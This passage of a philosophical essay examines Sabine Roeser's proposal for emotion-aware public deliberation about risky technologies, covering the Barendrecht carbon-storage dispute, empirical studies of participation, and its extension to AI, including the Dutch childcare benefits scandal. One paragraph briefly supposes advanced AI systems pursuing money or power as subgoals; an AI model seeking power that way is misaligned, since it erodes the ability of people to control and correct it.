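But second-order emotions can mislead as well. Steinert and Roeser point out that guilt and shame push people to conform to prevailing rules about who may feel what, such as the expectation that women should not show rage. A woman who is ashamed of her anger at a meeting may be responding to that expectation, and if so, she should question the shame rather than give up the anger. They therefore distinguish whether an emotion fits its object from whether other people find it acceptable. Fear of a tiny dog doesn't fit because the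 dog isn't dangerous, while laughter at a funny joke fits but may still be out of place. A moderator who tells an angry man to calm down is treating his anger as unacceptable but hasn't yet considered whether he is right to be angry.

Roeser also recommends using art. In her chapter *Socially extended moral deliberation about risks*, she argues that it can make abstract problems concrete, take people beyond a narrow personal perspective and let them explore new scenarios. A short film set in Barendrecht in 2150, for example, might get participants to ask who will be monitoring the gas by then. In a commentary on Roeser's 2018 book, Steffen Steinert, a Delft philosopher who has written with her, doubts that art makes people more compassionate and says he could find no study showing that it does. Roeser agrees that art can mislead and manipulate, and says people need several perspectives and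 a setting in which to examine both the work and their response to it. This is sensible, but it gives art a smaller role. The film gives participants something to discuss, but they still need the other checks to find out whether it has misled them.

### Whether one meeting is enough

Steinert also objects more broadly that emotions do good only under certain conditions. Empathy can motivate cruelty, as the psychologist Paul Bloom has argued, and collective anger has often fuelled hatred and exclusion. Steinert thinks emotions need institutions and procedures to support them. He grants that Roeser's guidelines (he counts ten in the book) can improve a discussion, but a discussion is a one-off event, and he asks how people would become more emotionally sensitive. His suggestions include night schools, school lessons and virtual reality.

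Roeser replies that people can cultivate their emotions through reflection, deliberation with others, and art. She also wants emotional education in families, in schools, and in training for fields such as medicine, economics and technology, and compares this with Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by habit. This is a reasonable account of how emotions improve, but the process would take decades, and officials who have to decide about a gas field next year must work with residents as they are now. They could at least hold several meetings, which would give residents time to calm down or get angrier in between. The danger that Steinert sees in empathy is harder to remove, because a moderator can ask about people nobody has mentioned only if she thinks of them herself.

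In their 2020 article, Steinert and Roeser add four complications. One is that some emotions persist after the person has stopped believing what would justify them. Suppose our resident accepts everything the geologist says and is still afraid. Her fear may be mistaken, her reasoning may have missed something, or each may be right about a different aspect of the plan. Steinert and Roeser advise against automatically siding with the reasoning. But it is hard to know when to stop looking for a hidden concern. A resident who can't name any condition under which she would be less worried may have a phobia, or she may think it is simply wrong to leave waste underground for later generations, so the moderator has to ask for her reasons too.

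People also predict their own feelings badly, overestimating how strongly they will react to an event and how long they will take to recover from a bad one. Residents who expect to lie awake for years above the gas may be sleeping normally within months, and supporters who expect lasting pride in a pioneering project may forget about it just as quickly. Discussion leaders can watch for such predictions and ask people to reflect on them. They should be careful how they use the answers, though, because people can get used to a burden that nobody should have imposed on them.

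Mixed emotions are easier to use. A resident may be hopeful about the climate and angry about the site at the same time, which a show of hands for and against would hide. Steinert and Roeser take this as a sign that two of the resident's values conflict, and want moderators to encourage people to talk about both feelings. They also suggest that researchers ask people to record their emotions in diaries over a longer period, which would partly address the complaint about single meetings.

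Collective emotions, which people share and know that they share, are the hardest for a moderator to deal with. They can hold a protest movement together and deepen its conflict with the other side. Steinert and Roeser adopt a test from the philosopher Mikko Salmela. A collective emotion is fitting if it responds to a concern the group shares, and if the group's outlook is coherent and doesn't depend on ignoring evidence. Steinert and Roeser add that an outlook can be rational in this sense and still be morally wrong, as a racist's can be. No moderator can examine a crowd's outlook while the crowd is booing. At the theatre in Barendrecht, the speeches drew repeated applause, and it would have been very hard to get any one speaker to question her anger. Discussion at small tables is probably a better safeguard than any question a moderator could ask from the stage.

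### From discussion to decision

Roeser and Pesch want to hear all stakeholders but don't say how organisers should select them. Brunsting and colleagues report that Shell's first meeting at Barendrecht drew sixty people, half of them professionals, and that many of the rest were active in local politics. A year later the municipality sent every citizen a personal letter, and more than 1,100 people came. Neither audience was necessarily a cross-section of the town, and people elsewhere who would benefit from lower emissions had no obvious place at either meeting. Organisers can fill this gap fairly easily by combining the guidelines with a citizens' jury and using its selection method.

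It is harder to say how participants should weigh conflicting values. Even if everyone understands both that Barendrecht would bear an unfair share of burdens and that the project would help the climate, the 2016 paper contains no method for reaching a verdict. Roeser and Steinert (2023), in *Emotions, Risk, and Responsibility*, discuss several methods. Designers can try to change the project so that it serves more of the values. If that fails, one option is satisficing, which means setting a minimum for each value and making trade-offs only above those minimums. For carbon storage, the government might set a safety standard and a limit on the burdens any one town bears, and then choose the cheapest site that meets both.

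Roeser and Steinert think emotions can help here by indicating how important each value is to people. But a resident who shouts may care no more than a neighbour who hates speaking in public, and Saam's findings about emotional capital suggest that practised speakers would have an advantage. How much people care about a value also differs from how much it ought to count, a distinction that Roeser, as a moral realist, has particular reason to maintain. Roeser and Steinert accept that people's emotions and values can be morally unjustifiable, but they leave to further research how to evaluate diverging emotions and how to embed emotions in democratic decisions.

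The paper also doesn't settle who decides. A minister could follow the eighth guideline by announcing that he will read a summary of the discussion with an open mind and then make the decision himself. Brunsting and colleagues would go further and give the main stakeholders equal power to influence the decision. They think the government could have prevented the deadlock at Barendrecht by involving the municipality in preparing the environmental assessment. They would also refuse to negotiate over unrealistic demands, such as zero risk.

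In the end the Dutch government used a simpler rule: the project could not continue without local support. By Roeser's definition, this is populism if officials apply the rule without asking why people object. Officials could answer that criticism by holding an emotional deliberation first. But Roeser and Pesch don't say what the government may do if the residents examine their fears carefully, understand the case for storage, and still refuse.

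## Tests of the approach and its extension to AI

Roeser and Pesch end their paper by claiming three benefits for emotional deliberation. It should be fairer, because everyone can express what they value in an accessible way. It should lead to morally better decisions, because emotions bring out considerations that other methods miss. And people should be more willing to accept the outcome, because they will feel respected and heard. The three categories come from Daniel Fiorino, who argued in 1989 that public participation in general improves decisions in these ways, so Roeser and Pesch claim that attention to emotion improves them further. They treat acceptance as a welcome by-product and criticise officials who make it the goal.

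Roeser and Pesch call their approach a sketch, and their paper contains no trial of it. Comparing an emotional deliberation with a meeting like the one at Barendrecht would give only weak evidence that asking about emotions helps, because the emotional deliberation would also have round tables, politer experts and an open outcome, any of which could explain a better result. A proper test would keep those features the same and vary only whether the moderator asks about emotions.

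Researchers could test fairness by recording who speaks and for how long, and by asking people with little schooling whether they managed to say what mattered to them. They could test acceptance by asking the people who didn't get their way, some months later, whether they accept the decision. Moral quality is much harder to test. Researchers could count the moral considerations each group raises and check whether its recommendation deals with them, but a longer list doesn't guarantee a better decision. Roeser thinks there is a correct answer about whether a risk is acceptable, but nobody has an established set of correct answers to compare the groups' recommendations with.

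### Apel's wind park experiment

The nearest thing to a test is Apel's (2022) master's thesis in psychology from the University of Groningen, *The Influence of an Emotion-Based Approach versus a Rational Approach*, which analysed online answers from 195 residents of the Netherlands. Participants imagined that their municipality was planning wind parks and might hold neighbourhood meetings about them. One group of 47 wrote two arguments for such a meeting, based on facts they knew about wind parks. The other 148 first read that their neighbours felt happy, alarmed or hopeless, depending on the group. They looked at photographs of faces showing those emotions, ranked similar emotions by how strongly they felt them, and then wrote two arguments based on their own feelings. Finally, all participants rated how willing they were to take part in the decision, on a scale from 1 to 5.

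Apel expected the emotional framing to make people more willing, but average willingness was 2.4 with the emotional framing and 2.7 with the rational one. The difference was not significant (p = 0.19), meaning a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five even if the framing had no effect. Apel calculated that the comparison needed 1,930 people, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Still, a rough calculation from the reported figures suggests that the emotional framing could have lowered willingness by as much as 0.6 points or raised it by as much as 0.1, so a large benefit is unlikely.

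The thesis nevertheless concludes, based on indirect effects, that considering people's emotions can make them more willing to participate. People with happy neighbours reported 0.40 points more positive feeling than the rational group, and among all participants each extra point of positive feeling went with 0.58 points more willingness. Multiplying the two gives an indirect gain in willingness of 0.23 points. A similar calculation for people with hopeless neighbours gives a gain of 0.11 points through low-energy negative emotions such as sadness. The figure for high-energy negative emotions such as stress was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

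These gains didn't produce an overall gain. The people with happy neighbours were 0.10 points less willing than the rational group, and those with hopeless neighbours were 0.26 points less willing. Neither difference was significant, but something else seems to have offset whatever the framing gained through feelings. Apel also could randomly assign people to a framing but not to a feeling. Someone who already likes wind parks may be both happier about the imaginary one and more willing to attend a meeting about it, in which case making people happier wouldn't make them more willing to attend.

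The scenarios differed in more than emotion. The emotional ones put the wind park about 2,000 metres from the participant's neighbourhood, while the rational one gave no distance. In the scenarios with alarmed or hopeless neighbours, participants read that the municipality was going ahead "regardless". The hopeless neighbours also felt that nobody was considering their concerns, despite public participation. People who had just read this might understandably be reluctant to participate. An organiser who followed Roeser and Pesch's guideline about an open outcome could not have told them that the project was going ahead regardless.

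More basically, nobody deliberated. No moderator asked what lay behind a feeling, no neighbour answered back, and there was no decision to accept or reject. Willingness to attend isn't one of the three promised benefits either, although a procedure can hardly be fair if many of the people affected stay away. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against one way of advertising a meeting, and hardly bears on what would happen once people got there. (The university also warns on the thesis itself that a pass doesn't guarantee the quality of the research.)

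One of Apel's recommendations conflicts with the idea of emotional deliberation. The thesis advises practitioners to guide residents' negative emotions toward low-energy ones, because these went with more willingness to participate. A council that made alarmed residents sad instead might get a few more of them to attend, but it would be manipulating them, as Hall warned, and it still wouldn't know what had alarmed them.

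### Who wants to take part

Two real projects provide better evidence about attendance. *Opposing out loud versus supporting in silence* (Liu, Perlaviciute and Squintani, 2022) reports three surveys of people living within 1,500 metres of two sites where the municipality of Groningen was planning wind parks. The surveys took place between October 2019 and December 2020 and received 519, 358 and 291 usable responses. Each time, people with stronger negative emotions, such as anger and powerlessness, were more willing to take part in the decision, and people with stronger positive emotions were less willing. The correlations were weak. The largest was 0.30, so negative emotion accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in willingness.

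In Apel's experiment, by contrast, people with more positive feelings were more willing to participate. Liu and colleagues explain their result by loss aversion, the tendency to act more readily to prevent a loss than to secure a gain. The municipality backed the wind parks, so supporters could expect to get them without participating. The surveys are better evidence here because respondents were thinking about turbines that might be built near their homes.

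Residents who would never accept the wind parks were also more willing to take part than residents who would accept them on certain conditions, such as a fair sharing of costs and benefits. This is awkward for Roeser and Pesch, because their question "Under what conditions would you be less worried?" works best with people who have conditions, and those people are somewhat less likely to attend. If a meeting is open to anyone, the participants may be angrier than the neighbourhood as a whole. Liu and colleagues suggest surveying the wider population too, so that organisers can check whether the meeting reflects it.

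They also cite Roeser and Pesch and recommend that policymakers ask people what emotions they feel about a project. This is sensible, but a survey of who wants to come can't show what happens when a moderator asks about emotions. The recommendation rests more on theory that Roeser helped to develop. In *Emotional responses to energy projects* (2018), Perlaviciute, Steg and colleagues, including Roeser, argue that a project evokes emotions when people see it as supporting or violating their core values. If so, asking about the emotion should often reveal one of those values.

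### Whether an open outcome would be enough

People may accept decisions because they had some influence over them, whether or not anyone asked how they felt. *Public participation in decision making, perceived procedural fairness and public acceptability* (Liu, Bouman and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments on influence, mostly with psychology students. In one, 90 participants read about a planned wind park. Those who read that the energy company would decide everything rated the process 3.05 out of 7 for fairness, while those who read that a board with half its seats for citizens would decide rated it 4.27.

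In the other two experiments, the plan was to save energy by moving the students' own lectures out of the city centre and spreading them from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m., with some at weekends. Students thought the process was fairer if they could influence whether the move happened than if they could choose only details, such as whether lectures started at 7 or 8 a.m. Nobody in any of the three experiments discussed their feelings about the plan.

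Real influence can make a procedure seem fairer without any attention to emotion. The effect of influence on acceptance is less clear. Students who thought the process was fair also liked the project more, but giving people more influence raised average acceptance in only one of the three experiments. In the other two, more influence was associated with lower acceptance once the researchers controlled for perceived fairness. They suggest that people may doubt whether citizens know enough to decide.

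*The more public influence, the better*, a later paper by Liu, Bouman and colleagues (2021), supports that suspicion. In both the Netherlands and China, people were no more accepting of an energy project when citizens had full control than when citizens shared it with others. People credited a mixed panel of experts and citizens with more expertise than a panel of citizens alone, even one that could consult experts. This result is consistent with Roeser and Pesch's approach, since they also want experts and citizens to deliberate together.

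These findings don't refute Roeser and Pesch's prediction about acceptance. The students rated a project before anyone had decided on it, whereas Roeser and Pesch expect people to accept the decision, which might be to reject the project. But the findings do make the prediction harder to test. If a council gives residents a real say over a waste site, asks about their fears, and finds them fairly satisfied afterwards, much of that satisfaction could come from having a say rather than from being asked about their fears.

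Deliberation might also influence the emotions of people who don't take part, who are most of those affected by a decision. In *Emotional Upscaling Effects of Deliberative Institutions*, Muradova argues that deliberation among citizens can help correct the wider public's misperceptions about climate change, partly by easing the negative emotions that corrections often provoke. She tested this in a survey experiment that presented imagined scenarios to 3,000 people in the UK.

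Even a large calming effect would not show that emotional deliberation works as Roeser intends, because calming people is not always an improvement. It helps when someone who is annoyed at being corrected about sea levels calms down. But when someone is indignant because her town is getting the waste again, calming her is an improvement only if she has heard a good answer. Counting calmer participants as successes would not distinguish these cases.

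### Emotional deliberation about AI

In her keynote lecture *Moral Emotions and the Promises and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Roeser (2021) called for "emotional-moral deliberation" about the role AI should play in society. Her first reason was that moral emotions help people assess AI for fairness, dignity, responsibility and autonomy, as they do with other risky technologies. Her second was that human emotions "presumably by definition outperform" AI in ethical sensitivity and imagination, because these capacities depend on having a body and a place in the world. She therefore argued that people should think carefully about which tasks to give to machines and which to keep.

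The case for deliberation doesn't depend on the claim about what AI lacks. The feelings of people who live near a nuclear reactor can be informative even though the reactor has none. Even if an AI system were an excellent moral reasoner, people would still have to decide whether they wanted it to rule on their benefits, and who would be accountable for its mistakes. A participant could raise the claim about AI's limits as one consideration among others, and other participants could reject it.

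### Needs, values and emotions

Danielsen and Roeser (2025) defend both claims in *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent to the assessment*. Their argument about AI's limits combines ideas from two philosophers. Soran Reader holds that important values rest on needs, which she defines as requirements without which our very being is at risk. Martha Nussbaum holds that emotions are judgements about what matters to a person's flourishing. On the combined view, human needs give rise to values, and values give rise to emotions. People need attachments to others, for example, so they value trust and are hurt when a friend lies to them. AI has no body and no such needs. Danielsen and Roeser conclude that it cannot feel human emotions or genuinely reason according to human values, and that it should at most support decisions that affect people's lives.

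They consider the reply that an AI system needs data, and answer that a car needs fuel in the same sense and that both needs ultimately serve human purposes. They also discuss advanced systems that might pursue money or power as a step towards some larger goal. They grant that such subgoals could play the same role in AI that needs play in people, but argue that any values that developed from them would be neither human nor moral.

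But where a value comes from doesn't settle who can apply it. Danielsen and Roeser quote Nussbaum's remark that a being who doesn't face the risk of death cannot have the virtue of courage. That may be true, but such a being might still recognise courage in a firefighter. Similarly, a system that assesses benefit claims needs to recognise hardship more than it needs to experience it. An AI system trained on extensive human writing might, without feeling anything, correctly predict that a demand for repayment will cause a family to lose its home, and count this heavily against the demand.

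Danielsen and Roeser could reply that such a system wouldn't really understand why losing a home matters, and they may be right. But Roeser has allowed that purely rational moral intuitions may exist, so a lack of emotion alone can't settle the question. To decide whether to delegate a task, a government mainly needs to know how often and how badly the system goes wrong, and whether the people affected can challenge it.

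### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Danielsen and Roeser's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, whose causes they trace to about 2005. In their account, the tax authorities used an automated system that singled out families with dual nationality and non-Western immigrant backgrounds for extra scrutiny. A tiny mistake could put a family on a blacklist and lead to a demand for enormous sums. Many families were ruined, marriages broke up, and the authorities took many children away from their parents. A parliamentary committee called its report "Unprecedented Injustice", and the government fell in 2021. Many families were still waiting for compensation in 2025.

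The case is weak evidence that AI lacks moral sensitivity. Danielsen and Roeser themselves say that the system had racist assumptions built into it and that nobody in the government responded to the families. The people who made those assumptions and ignored those families had bodies, needs and emotions. A system for picking out suspect claims is also poor evidence about large language models, which the paper mentions at the start. These models can at least discuss what a repayment would do to a family.

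The case is better evidence that officials should listen to people's emotions. An official who asked a distraught parent what had happened might have discovered the injustice years earlier. A lawyer who calmly noticed that the system treated people as guilty until they proved their innocence might have discovered it too. Emotions can also do damage, since indignation about benefit fraud can make harsh rules popular. Danielsen and Roeser accept that emotions may be biased, and say that compassion and respect for everyone's dignity have to counteract racist and xenophobic emotions.

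The residents of Barendrecht knew about the plan for the gas field beneath their town, but someone whom an algorithm has marked as suspicious may know nothing about the system until the letter arrives. There may therefore be no fear or anger to discuss before the harm is done. To hold an emotional deliberation about such a system, organisers would have to find people who might be affected and describe the system to them, and Hayenhjelm's worry about descriptions would apply again.

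Suppose the moderator asks everyone at the table what they are afraid of. A mother says she is afraid of owing €20,000 because she forgot a signature. A caseworker says he is afraid to overrule a high risk score, because his manager will blame him if the family turns out to be cheating. The mother fears a disproportionate penalty, which the government could address by capping repayments for honest mistakes. The caseworker's fear suggests that human review of the system may not work in practice, which would matter because Danielsen and Roeser want a human to keep meaningful control over such decisions.

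### Nurses and an audio play

Bergamin and Roeser (2025) describe a problem like the caseworker's in *Technological mediation of emotional practices*, an article about AI in healthcare. They imagine a nurse who knows a patient with dementia well. A monitoring system predicts that he will become agitated and recommends sedation. The nurse suspects that he only needs a walk, but she follows the recommendation and afterwards isn't sure she did the right thing. Bergamin and Roeser call such frictions "emotional glitches" and think they reveal how a technology is changing the way people care for one another. A moderator could ask about emotions like the nurse's unease.

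In another of their examples, a system detects signs of stress and poor sleep in a patient who says he is fine. The nurse stays a few minutes longer, and he admits that he is in pain at night and didn't want to burden the staff. The system has helped the nurse notice a need she might have missed. So even if AI has no moral sensitivity of its own, it can sometimes increase other people's. Deliberation about its role should include cases like this one as well as that of the sedated patient.

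Danielsen and Roeser's example from art is an audio play by the Norwegian artist Toril Johannessen, *The Invention and Conclusion of the Eye* (2017). A scientist called Mx is using a language model to help write an encyclopaedia entry about the future of vision. She looks forward to "clear sight", in which technology lets the brain form images from numbers and statistics instead of through the eyes, and everybody sees the same thing. When she tries to discuss this with the model, it only echoes what she said earlier. Danielsen and Roeser interpret the play as taking the ideal of pure objectivity to an absurd extreme. They expect listeners to feel curious or uneasy, and to ask whether they want to live in such a world.

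This interprets the play without studying its listeners, and a blind listener might find the idea of seeing without eyes wonderful. The play is also only distantly related to the decisions a council or ministry has to make. To discuss a benefits system, a moderator would probably do better with two short dramas, one about a family opening a letter and another about a family whose payment arrived quickly because a computer had handled the claim.

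No public deliberation on AI seems to have used Roeser and Pesch's procedure, though citizens have discussed AI in other formats. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) cites a deliberative poll on AI in the public sector. In such a poll, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, discuss the subject in small moderated groups, and then answer the questionnaire again. This format would suit a test of emotional deliberation well. Moderators could ask people in half the groups what they feel and why, and people in the other half only what they think, while keeping everything else the same.
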